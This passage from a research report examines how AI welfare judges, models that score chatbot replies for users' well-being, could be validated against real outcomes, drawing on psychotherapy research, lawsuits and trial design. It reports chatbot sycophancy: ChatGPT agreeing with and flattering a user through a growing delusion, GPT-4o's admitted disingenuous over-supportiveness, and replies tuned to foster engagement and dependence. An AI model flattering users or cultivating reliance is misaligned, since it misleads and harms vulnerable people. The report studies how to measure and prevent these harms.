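A correlation can also be zero when the effect follows a curve. Suppose patients improve by 4 points on average when their therapist scores 1 out of 5 for adherence, by 7 points at 2, 8 at 3, 7 at 4 and 4 at 5. With equal numbers of patients at each level, the correlation between adherence and improvement is exactly zero, although patients whose therapists score 3 improve twice as much as those whose therapists score 1 or 5. *The perceived importance of alliance and technique* notes that researchers have proposed a curve of this kind. A welfare rubric that added a point for every mention of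 friends would not capture it. *Treatment adherence* offers some support for flexibility, as therapists who varied how closely they followed the method within a single treatment had better outcomes. This variation accounted for about 10% of the differences in outcome after the researchers controlled for the alliance.

Adherence ratings also depend on the manual being right. If two methods work equally well, a therapist who swaps one for the other loses points without harming anyone. A judge that applies a company's published principles has a similar problem, because it checks replies against a document whose effects on people nobody has measured.

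### Ratings of the relationship

The alliance between therapist and patient predicts outcomes more consistently. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples with about 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Only 2% of the samples had a negative correlation, and the result did not differ reliably between types of therapy.

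Patients supplied most of these ratings by answering questionnaires with items such as "My therapist and I respect each other". They also reported many of the outcomes, so a patient who tends to answer cheerfully would have raised both. But outside observers' ratings of the alliance correlated with outcomes nearly as well as patients' own ratings did (0.22 compared with 0.25, both from a stricter analysis than the 0.278). Cheerful answering therefore probably explains only a small part of the link.

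The observers' figure is also the fairer one to compare with ratings of technique, since experts made those from recordings too. At 0.22, the figure for the alliance is well above the 0.02 to 0.06 for adherence. The gap with competence is less certain, because the confidence interval for the update's 0.17 reaches 0.26.

The alliance may predict more because it includes the patient's side of the work. Nadia has to agree that riding the underground is worth trying before she will do it, whereas an adherence rating records only that the therapist proposed it. Flückiger and colleagues point out that nobody can code a single response as "the alliance", because it develops over a course of treatment. A judge that scores one reply at a time therefore can't rate it. The alliance also differs from user approval. Flückiger and colleagues note that therapists need not accept a patient's goals, and that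 a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation.

### Does a good alliance cause improvement?

Robert DeRubeis, one of the three researchers behind the 2010 analysis of technique, had proposed another explanation with a colleague in 1990. They suggested that the alliance is a by-product of how ill patients were at the start and how much they improved in the first few sessions, since people who already feel better think well of their therapist.

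Suppose 200 patients start therapy and half of them feel better by the third session. Of the 100 who feel better, 80 rate the alliance with their therapist highly and 70 eventually recover. Of the 100 who don't, 30 rate it highly and 30 recover. Within each group, patients recover at the same rate whatever rating they gave, so the alliance has no effect on recovery. Yet 59% of the patients who rated it highly recover, compared with 39% of the rest.

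Some evidence fits this account. Alliance ratings from the last few sessions correlated with outcomes at 0.30, compared with 0.22 for ratings from the first five. This could be because patients near the end of treatment know how it has gone, but Flückiger and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that measurements taken close together usually correlate more. The early figure is the relevant one for forecasting, and those early ratings account for about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

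Factors such as patients' initial symptoms and early progress seem to explain little of the correlation between session ratings and outcomes. In 66 studies, researchers reported the correlation both before and after adjusting for such factors. The adjustment lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers could adjust only for factors they had measured, so others may still explain part of the correlation.

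A stricter method tracks each patient from session to session to test whether a better alliance than usual for that patient precedes fewer symptoms than usual. Stable differences between patients, such as a cheerful temperament, can't produce that pattern. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2020) applied this method to pooled data from individual patients. According to the summary in *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, alliance and symptoms influenced each other over the first seven sessions, so both sides of the dispute seem to be partly right. The two sides also disagree about what the older studies found. Flückiger and colleagues list a 1999 study by Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand among those in which the alliance predicted later improvement, while sceptics list it among those that found no such link.

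*Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists whose alliances are better on average also get somewhat better results. One patient's early improvement is less likely to explain this link, because it has little effect on an average over a whole caseload. The equivalent for chatbots is comparing versions rather than users.

Flückiger and colleagues consider a direct experiment impossible because it would be unethical to assign patients to a bad alliance. Chatbot researchers can come closer to one by randomising how warm a chatbot is. When Kirk and colleagues did this, the warm versions produced more attachment but no better emotional health. This weakens the case for using warmth alone as a sign that a chatbot is good for its users. It doesn't refute the alliance research, because warmth corresponds at most to the bond, and the participants had no treatment goals to agree on.

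### Machine ratings of therapy sessions

Human raters are slow, which is one reason the samples were small. Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, instead used a deep-learning model to label what therapists wrote to patients in England who had CBT by instant messaging between 2012 and 2018. The labels let the researchers measure how much of each ingredient of therapy a patient had received. They started with 90,934 session transcripts from 17,572 patients, and the final analysis included 14,899 patients.

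Patients filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety at their first assessment and before every session. The main outcomes were engagement with treatment and reliable improvement, which means a fall in symptoms too large for measurement error to explain.

Patients who got more cognitive and behavioural techniques were more likely to improve and to stay engaged. The American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* adds that more talk unrelated to therapy was associated with a lower chance of both. Some of this talk is useful, such as a greeting that tells the patient what to expect.

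This does not necessarily contradict the finding that expert ratings of technique predict almost nothing. With 14,899 patients, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.023, about the size of the adherence correlation that Webb and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Therapists also have more room to differ in routine care than in a closely supervised trial.

The association may also not be causal. Therapists may drop a planned exercise when a patient arrives in distress, and motivated patients may get through more exercises but would have recovered faster even without them. A later study by the same group makes the role of motivation more plausible. According to HealthExec, the model in that study sorted the words of more than 33,000 patients into five categories and matched human accuracy in three. The review *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*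 reports that patients who expressed a wish or commitment to change were more likely to improve. If that commitment also led therapists to use more techniques, it would explain part of the first result.

The model's labels describe what therapists said without judging it. Other systems try to score quality, and *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* describes one that does so for whole CBT sessions. Developers usually train such systems on human ratings, which limits how well the systems can predict patients' outcomes. If a system's scores correlate at 0.8 with the human ratings, and its errors are unrelated to outcomes, then its correlation with outcomes will be 0.8 times that of the human ratings. For example, if human ratings of competence correlate at 0.17 with outcomes, the system's scores will correlate at about 0.14. The same arithmetic applies to an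 AI judge that a developer has tuned to match clinicians.

Several larger or newer datasets now join machine ratings to patients' records:

- *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome* covers 2,974 sessions at a university counselling centre, with machine ratings of empathy, open questions and reflections. It includes 610 clients but only 48 therapists, so a comparison between therapists could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.4 or more.
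- *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* uses messages between clients and licensed therapists on the app Talkspace. Fierce Healthcare puts the total at 20 million texts. The researchers measured satisfaction as well as depression symptoms, so the same data could reveal whether a rating that predicts contented clients also predicts healthier ones.
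- *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* applies language models to 1,573 sessions, which makes it the closest of the three to an AI judge in method.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The messaging therapy that Ewbank and colleagues studied resembles chatbot use in several ways. Patients typed to someone they couldn't see and came back for more sessions, and a program scored the transcripts against written categories. Distance doesn't seem to weaken the link between therapeutic alliance and outcomes. Across 23 samples of patients who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275, almost the same as in person. But most of those patients were following a structured CBT course for a particular disorder, which few chatbot users do.

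In therapy, both sides also know the goal. If a patient wants fewer panic attacks, researchers know what to measure. A chatbot user may ask about a tax form one day and an argument with their brother the next, without expecting any particular improvement over the following months. Even the same outcome can mean different things in the two settings. Staying engaged counts as a success in therapy, where the course is meant to end, but it may be a sign of dependence in a chatbot user.

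The messaging service collected a symptom score before every session, as part of the treatment. IEEE EMBS quotes one of the service's researchers, who calls the combination of a full record and a measured outcome ideal for data science. By contrast, someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has no reason to fill in a depression questionnaire first.

Therapy patients start out unwell, so their symptoms have room to improve, whereas many chatbot users have little to recover from. Clinicians also know who their patients are and can respond when one gets worse. A chatbot company seldom knows which users are depressed or already seeing a therapist, so it could credit its chatbot with an improvement that came from therapy.

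## Why so few judges have been tested against outcomes

Testing a welfare judge requires users' conversations and a later measurement of the same people. Six obstacles help explain why the two are rarely combined. Most are real difficulties that a large chatbot company could overcome, but the last, a company's interest in not knowing the result, is harder to remove.

### Conversations in one place, outcomes in another

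Chatbot companies store conversations, but Anderson and colleagues write that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed someone's behaviour or helped with the problem they brought. University researchers can survey people for months, but they can't see the chats unless participants share them. People who accept a chatbot's terms of use have not agreed to let outside researchers match their messages with their answers to a depression questionnaire.

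Outsiders do sometimes obtain conversations, and the Florida Attorney General's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI cites two examples. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told users yes about ten times as often as no. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the chat logs of Allan Brooks, who came to believe over weeks of talking to ChatGPT that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

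The newspaper had conversations but didn't know what happened to the users afterward. Adler knew the outcome too, but only for Brooks, whose case drew attention because it went badly. To find out whether agreement predicts delusion, Adler would also need data on users whose chatbots agreed just as often but who came to no harm, and there may be many such users. The newspaper's ratio of ten yeses for every no is 91% agreement, so the 86% in Brooks's case could be ordinary, although the two counts probably defined agreement differently.

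Some people object that following users over time is too intrusive, because a company would have to collect even more about their private lives. Anderson and colleagues accept this danger but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits this. They propose opt-in follow-up surveys that collect as little data as possible.

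Outside researchers could test a welfare judge against outcomes without the conversations leaving the company. In its platform study, OpenAI kept only the classifiers' labels. A company could run a welfare judge the same way, ask consenting users a month later how they are doing, and give the researchers one row of scores and survey answers per person. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse.

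### Models that change before the results arrive

A four-week trial takes much longer than four weeks because researchers also have to recruit people, analyse the data and write up the results. OpenAI and MIT published the first results of their GPT-4o trial in March 2025. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. In October, OpenAI changed how its default model handled emotional reliance, and Fang and colleagues posted their revised analysis of the GPT-4o data. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Chi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 in a study from the same year.

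Research on social media has been slower still. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports experiments from the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and it appeared in a journal in November 2026. Part of that delay is ordinary academic publishing, but if a chatbot company waited even one year for results, they would describe a product it no longer sold.

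Lawyers also have to rely on evidence that may predate the current version of a product. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI over harm to users. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, all of the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states respond that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous.

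This delay matters less for a judge than for a chatbot. If researchers keep the conversations and survey answers from one trial, they can run next year's judge on the same conversations and compare its scores with the recorded outcomes. That would take days instead of months. The archive would slowly become less relevant, since new models may go wrong in new ways, especially after training on the judge's scores. But if a judge could not predict how users of last year's chatbot fared, its developer would need a good reason to trust its scores for a newer chatbot.

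### Scores for replies, outcomes for people

Judges usually score one reply at a time, but loneliness and regret are outcomes for a person who has received hundreds of replies. Anderson and colleagues argue that scoring replies singly hides harms that build up. Families of people who came to harm describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, and rarely a single catastrophic reply, so a judge might have given each reply a 3 or a 4.

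*Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of counsellors who answer people in crisis by text message, used a judge on a larger unit. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the last six turns of each conversation and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the conversation had ended. It looked for signs such as thanks, relief or continued distress. They then made two checks:

- The scores correlated at 0.47 with a separate signal, based on simple rules, of whether the person had disengaged. The judge gave 3 or less to 94% of the conversations that the rules marked as disengaged.
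- One of the researchers read 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least 2 points, and in 47 of them picked the same conversation as the judge as having ended better.

Both checks cover only the conversation itself. A user who types "thank you" may feel no better the next morning, and one who stops replying may have gone to find a friend. In the second check, the researcher probably relied on much the same signs as the judge.

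Combining a person's scores into one number, as discussed earlier, deals with most of the mismatch, and the scale of OpenAI's platform study suggests that computing costs are manageable. But a combined score will miss patterns that appear only across several replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out, so that early replies can be judged by what follows. Someone would still have to measure outcomes to train that model.

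### Small effects and rare disasters

The social media experiments suggest how small the effects might be. People who deactivated Facebook for all six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated it for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 SD. A gain of 0.060 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Two versions of one chatbot would probably differ by less, because the experiments measured the effect of giving up a whole product for five extra weeks.

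A small average can hide large effects on a few people. If 6% of users improved by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average gain would also be 0.06 SD. In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. A judge's scores might likewise predict outcomes for one group of users but not for the rest, and a test on a mixed sample could miss this.

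The deaths and delusions described in the lawsuits are hard to study for a different reason: they are rare. If long conversations with a chatbot led to a psychiatric emergency for one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have a 2% chance of including even one such person, and its organisers would rightly step in if they noticed. At the same rate, a company with 300 million users would have 3,000 cases, but it could study them only if it had some way of hearing about them.

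Sample size is therefore an obstacle mainly for researchers outside large companies. A university team that pays a few thousand participants can do little to enlarge its sample, whereas a large company could invite more people to a follow-up survey in a day than any trial described so far has recruited.

### No agreed outcome

A company knows what it wants from a sales conversation. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, that scores such conversations on seven criteria, including emotional empathy, pacing and the handling of objections. The researchers can compare those scores with business results, and it is clear whether a customer bought something.

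There is no such record for welfare, and people who study chatbots or sue their makers consider different harms. The MIT trial measured loneliness, social ties, dependence and problematic use. The Florida Attorney General also counts weaker critical thinking, citing an MIT Media Lab study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), the eight states allege emotional dependence, dangerous medical guidance and the reinforcement of delusions. A judge that predicts loneliness well might not predict delusions.

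Some of the disagreement is philosophical. If well-being means feeling good, a daily mood survey is a reasonable outcome measure. Anderson and colleagues point to a tradition going back to Aristotle, in which well-being means living well, and to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that it concerns achieving one's full human potential. By these standards, a person can be in pain and still be doing well. Their example is an athlete who suffers in the gym and takes pride in a personal record. The athlete's coach would score poorly on a mood survey taken halfway through the session.

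Researchers can test a judge without settling any of this, as long as they say which outcome they are using. Anderson and colleagues recommend existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They would add outcomes specific to the user's decision. For the user with the draining friends, one such outcome might be whether, two months later, they regret how they handled the situation.

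### What a company risks by finding out

A judge is useful for training before anyone validates it. Validation would take months and might show that the scores do not predict long-term outcomes, or that users do better when they use the chatbot less. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the user.

Publishing research on ChatGPT and loneliness brought OpenAI bad press in March 2025. Three days after the company and MIT released their two studies, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The studies had found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, who co-wrote the trial paper, warned against concluding that more use necessarily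 does harm. But the newsletter Platformer, in *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, wrote that OpenAI deserved "real credit" for paying for the research and releasing it openly.

A company's statements about its own product can also end up in court. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, PBS reported. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence. Texas filed its own suit in the same month, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state courts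 have yet to rule on these allegations. But a lawyer advising a chatbot company in late 2026 would think hard before approving a study that might find users becoming more dependent.

Meta's experience would make that lawyer even more cautious. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reports that, according to a court filing by American school districts, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then cancelled the study. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped because the method was flawed. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) reports his fuller explanation, that this was only a pilot and the people who felt better after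 quitting were those who already thought Facebook harmed them.

Stone's criticism is reasonable, but a control group that also stops for a short time, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, reduces the problem. Allcott and colleagues used such a group in 2020, in a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Their result was also unfavourable to the company, though small. It was published in a journal, but the public learned of that year's other unfavourable experiment from lawyers.

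More documents from the lawsuits have since become public, and they show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. O'Connor (2026) argues in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that industries with harmful products have a strong interest in "helping" science to answer questions about them, as tobacco companies did for decades. If that also applies to chatbots, a validation study run entirely by the developer would deserve some suspicion even if its results were good.

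However, companies that avoid research can still be sued. The school districts fault Meta for telling Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. In July 2026 Meta disclosed that four states were seeking as much as $1.4 trillion in penalties, and in August it agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. The states suing OpenAI say it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. A company could respond to such claims if it could show that it had followed its users over time and acted on what it learned.

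Regulators are asking for more testing, though perhaps not for testing against outcomes. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter demanding more rigorous testing from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A company could meet such a demand by having a judge score more simulated conversations. Regulators who want to know how users fare would have to ask companies to measure outcomes.

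Outside funders can pay for tests that companies would rather not run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the trial of personal advice described earlier, and the John Templeton Foundation, a charity, supported the paper by Anderson and colleagues. But outside funding doesn't give researchers access to ordinary users' conversations, so they still depend on the company or on users who donate theirs. A company could ease doubts about its motives by registering a study publicly and promising in advance to publish the result. Even without such a study, Anderson and colleagues want any provider that markets a well-being mode to disclose what it optimises for and how it evaluates the mode. Users would then at least know if the only evidence was an AI judge's score.

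### Whether a norm needs outcome evidence

Someone might say that developers skip this test because there is nothing to test. The argument has three premises:

1. A welfare verdict says that a reply respects the user, meaning that it is honest, doesn't exploit a weakness and leaves the user's decisions to the user.
2. Whether a reply respects someone depends on what the chatbot wrote and what it could have known at the time.
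3. Outcomes show only what happened afterwards.

It follows that no outcome could show that a verdict is wrong. The second and third premises seem right, since a reply can keep or break a norm whatever happens afterwards. The first is doubtful because it assumes that a welfare verdict is only about respect.

An honest reply can be distressing. Suppose Petra has spent six years on a novel and asks a chatbot whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The chatbot tells her that the dialogue is good, but that the story doesn't begin until page 90 and most agents will have stopped reading by then. A judge gives the reply a 5. Petra is miserable, and a month later she scores lower on a well-being questionnaire than she did before.

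If the 5 meant that the reply was honest and left the decision to her, her misery is no evidence against the score, and the argument holds. But if the 5 meant that the reply served her long-term interests, what happens next matters. She might rewrite the opening and be glad of the advice a year later, or she might give up writing, which she loved. The reply was equally honest in both cases, but it is hard to see how it served her long-term interests if she gave up writing. We could learn little about the judge from one person's year, but a good deal from the results for a thousand people in her position.

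A reply can be kind and still foster dependence. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot answers each time that the other person is probably just busy. A judge that checked only for respect would find little wrong with this answer, which is kind, may well be true, and leaves the user free to do as they like. Anderson and colleagues think the answer isn't wrong on its own, but that over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. The user may also become unable to get through an evening without asking.

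A judge that marks the reply down for this reason relies on the claim that repeated reassurance makes people dependent. Researchers could check this by following a thousand such users. If those who got reassurance were no more dependent than those who got a different answer, the low scores would have been mistaken.

A defender of the argument could reword the norm to leave out effects, for instance by saying that a chatbot must not invite people to depend on it. That rules out a reply ending with "you can always come to me", but not "they're probably just busy", which doesn't invite anything. A norm against replies that foreseeably foster dependence would cover the reassurance, but people can foresee which replies foster dependence only after someone has found out which ones do.

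Another defence of not testing judges against outcomes is that being told the truth is part of a person's interests, whatever the consequences. That seems right, so outcomes alone can't show whether a reply served the user's interests. Most people would not want a chatbot to tell novelists flattering lies, even if the lies kept them happy for years. But a person's interests also include their friendships, their health and their ability to manage without the chatbot, and a judge can only guess from a reply how it will affect those.

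Whether a reply serves a user's long-term interests is an empirical question, so a developer who scores replies against a principle about those interests needs evidence that the scores predict long-term outcomes. A developer can avoid this by writing a rubric about conduct alone, such as honesty and leaving the choice with the user. The verdicts could then be correct without any outcome data. But the developer could no longer say that high scores show the chatbot is good for people, which is probably what most users would take a "well-being" score to mean.

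Even a judge that scores only conduct can affect users once a company trains on its scores. Chehbouni and colleagues cite the measurement theorist Samuel Messick, who held that a valid evaluation should also consider the consequences of using it. Suppose training on honesty scores made a chatbot so blunt that many people in Petra's position stopped writing. Each verdict might still be correct, since each reply was honest, but the developer would have good reason to change the rubric, perhaps by adding a criterion on how to deliver bad news. The developer could learn that the rubric needed changing only by finding out what happened to the writers.

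## How a validation study could be run

A developer can test a welfare judge by running it on conversations from a finished trial and checking whether its scores predict how the participants fared. This takes days and needs no new participants, but it can't show that better-scoring replies cause better outcomes. To test that, the developer has to run a new trial in which some people get the replies the judge scores highest and others get replies with middling scores. Such a trial would need well over a thousand people and at least half a year.

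### Re-scoring a finished trial

Researchers need transcripts and questionnaire scores from the same people, who must have consented to this use of their transcripts. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues would suit this study because they kept the conversations and measured both attachment and loneliness. Participants rated the chatbot after about 37,500 conversations, so a judge would have many transcripts to score. If participants consented only to the original study, the team that holds the data would have to ask for their consent again.

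The judge should not be told which version of the chatbot a person used or how they fared. The researchers would remove the chatbot's instructions, any questionnaire answers and everything people wrote after the final survey. They can't hide the version completely, because a warm chatbot's replies will still sound warm. If the trial has been published, a judge model trained after the paper appeared may have learned the results from it. The researchers could avoid this by using an older model or an unpublished trial.

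The researchers should also freeze the judge's prompt before they look at any outcomes, because small changes in wording can change the scores a lot. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) gives an example from a study of chatbots trained in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Two judge models rated how well the counsellor kept to the client's goal. With the original rubric, they barely agreed (kappa = 0.33). With a refined rubric that required judges to quote the words behind their scores, kappa rose to 0.60.

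Improving a rubric in this way is fine as long as nobody checks it against the outcomes while revising it. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated wordings on 1,000 people, and none has a real link with loneliness. The best of the 20 will still correlate with loneliness at about 0.06 by luck. That is more than half the correlation of 0.10 that a perfect judge could show in the trial of sycophantic chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues. One solution is to choose the wording using a third of the participants, then score the other two-thirds once with that wording.

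Chehbouni and colleagues ask anyone who tunes a judge to report which models and prompts they tried and why they stopped. They also ask for the judge's settings and date of access, and for an open-source alternative if the judge is proprietary. Without an alternative, nobody could repeat the test if the company withdrew the model.

Once the judge has scored the conversations, the researchers average each person's scores, or use whatever other summary they chose in advance. They then fit the equation given earlier, with minutes of use added:

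final loneliness = a + b × judge's average score + c × starting loneliness + d × minutes of use

This study can adjust for minutes of use because it aims only to forecast outcomes. The developer already knows how long people chat, so a judge whose scores only reflect chatting time would add nothing to the forecast. The same adjustment distorted the comparison of voice and text in the MIT trial, which aimed to learn what effects voice had. The invented results below are for 1,200 people whose data the researchers had not used to fit the equation.

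| Information used in the forecast | Variation in final loneliness explained |
|---|---|
| Starting loneliness | 64.0% |
| Starting loneliness and judge's score | 64.7% |
| Starting loneliness, minutes of use and users' own ratings | 65.0% |
| All four | 65.2% |

The judge's score adds 0.7 percentage points to a forecast based on starting loneliness alone, but only 0.2 points to one that also uses minutes and ratings. Minutes and ratings therefore provide most of the score's predictive value at lower cost. The 0.2-point gain would still probably be statistically significant with 1,200 people, so a significance test alone would make this judge look more useful than it is.

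Researchers should also rerun the judge with the chatbot's replies deleted. If scores based on the users' messages alone predict loneliness equally well, the judge has mostly detected how unhappy people sound. This check will miss some cases because a reply often echoes what the user wrote. The judge might give a low score to a reply that was gloomy only because the user had described a bad week.

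Re-scoring therefore can't rule out confounding by need. It also can't show what would happen if a developer used the judge to choose replies, because the original trial didn't use the judge's scores to choose them.

### Serving the replies a judge scores highest

Companies already choose chatbot replies by score for other purposes. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) added a scoring model to a chatbot on Chai, an app where people talk to invented friends, mentors and characters. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, and the user got the one that scored highest for engagement. The researchers had trained the scoring model on signs of interest, such as whether people kept chatting after a reply.

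Choosing among a few candidate replies in this way lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The researchers tracked return visits for 30 days in groups of at least 10,000 new users, so the effect on what people do can last for weeks. They did not measure whether the users who came back were better off.

A welfare trial could use the same method with a different judge. Each time a participant sends a message:

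1. The chatbot writes eight candidate replies.
2. A safety filter deletes any dangerous ones, whichever group the person is in.
3. The judge scores the remaining candidates, using the frozen prompt.
4. A person in the top-score group gets the candidate with the highest score, and a person in the middle-score group gets the one in the middle of the ranking.

Suppose Leila writes that her sister hasn't answered her messages for a week, and asks whether to give up. One of the eight candidate replies tells her to wait outside her sister's flat until she comes out, and the filter deletes it. The other seven score 4.6, 4.1, 3.9, 3.7, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8. In the top-score group, Leila would get the 4.6 reply, which asks how their last conversation ended and suggests a short message that doesn't demand an answer. In the middle-score group, she would get the 3.7 reply, which says her sister is probably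 busy and waiting another week won't hurt. Neither reply is bad, and nobody knows which would leave Leila better off.

Assigning people to the groups at random prevents differences in their needs from confounding the comparison. Both groups wait for eight candidate replies to be generated, so neither gets slower replies. Serving the second group the lowest-scored reply instead of a middle-scored one would double the gap in scores and, if the effect grew in proportion, cut the number of people needed to about a quarter. But the developer would then be giving people the replies it had most reason to think harmful, whereas a middle-scored reply is close to what an ordinary chatbot would have sent.

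If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight candidates scores on average 1.42 standard deviations (SD) above the mean, and the best of sixteen scores 1.77 SD above. Doubling the number of candidates therefore adds only 0.35 SD. If half of the variation between candidates is random noise in the judge's scores, half of the winner's lead over the mean is luck. Scoring each candidate several times and averaging would reduce this noise.

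The judge could also compare candidates in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. In *Rolling With Resistance*, the judge's scores agreed only modestly with those of three experts. When the task was to pick which of two items showed more of a quality, the judge agreed with the experts' majority in 71% to 76% of the cases the experts could decide. The paper therefore bases its results on comparisons rather than absolute scores.

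A chatbot may also write eight replies so similar that there is no real choice between them. To guard against a similar problem, Kirk and colleagues first ran a smaller study with 297 people, which confirmed that people noticed the differences in warmth and that the steered replies were still coherent. A welfare trial could have a similar panel read replies from both groups before recruiting anyone else.

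The researchers would measure loneliness and dependence before the trial starts (dependence only for people who already use a chatbot) and again after 4, 12 and 26 weeks. They could serve the selected replies for 12 weeks, with loneliness at week 12 as the primary outcome, and then return everyone to the ordinary chatbot. The week 4 survey would show whether a shorter trial would have given the same answer, and the week 26 survey would show whether any difference lasted.

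The study should analyse all participants as part of the group they started in, even if they stop chatting. A judge might score replies highly for encouraging people to log off and see their friends. Leaving out people who took that advice would remove those the judge had helped most.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the size of the effect and on how well the starting scores predict the final ones. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula, which for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level is:

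people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in SD, and r is the correlation between people's starting and final scores. For an effect of 0.10 SD, the formula gives 1,570 people per group without using starting scores (r = 0). If r is 0.8, the factor 1 − r² is 0.36 and the number falls to about 565. Starting scores help this much because most of the differences in final loneliness existed before the trial. If 30% of people drop out, the researchers have to recruit 565 / 0.7, or about 810, per group.

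The table shows how these numbers change with other assumptions. The last two columns allow for 30% dropout.

| Correlation between starting and final scores | Finishing per group, effect of 0.10 SD | Recruited per group, effect of 0.10 SD | Recruited per group, effect of 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores not used | 1,570 | 2,240 | 8,970 |
| 0.50 | 1,177 | 1,680 | 6,730 |
| 0.62 | 966 | 1,380 | 5,520 |
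| 0.80 | 565 | 810 | 3,230 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for most questionnaires. Walters and colleagues found an average of 0.50 across 464 such correlations from 20 health trials, with half of them between 0.41 and 0.60. The correlation for a general well-being questionnaire was 0.62, but it came from one trial with fewer than 60 people. Loneliness may be steadier, since the coefficient linking starting to final loneliness in the MIT trial was 0.88. A developer who chose well-being as the primary outcome should therefore plan for more participants than one who chose loneliness.

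*Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* warns that the correlation between starting and final scores is likely to fall as a trial gets longer. Walters and colleagues found a small fall, about 0.003 a month. They also compared adjusting for starting scores with subtracting each person's starting score from their final one. With a correlation of 0.8, subtraction needs only slightly more people than adjustment, but below 0.5 it needs more than ignoring the starting scores.

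The effect size is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues planned their study of giving up AI assistants to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, but found a fall in loneliness of 0.10 SD. Choosing between replies from the same chatbot will probably do less than removing the chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a multi-site trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. These describe how the groups diverged over time, so they aren't directly the differences between the groups at the end, but they suggest that even an app designed to help people has small effects on loneliness.

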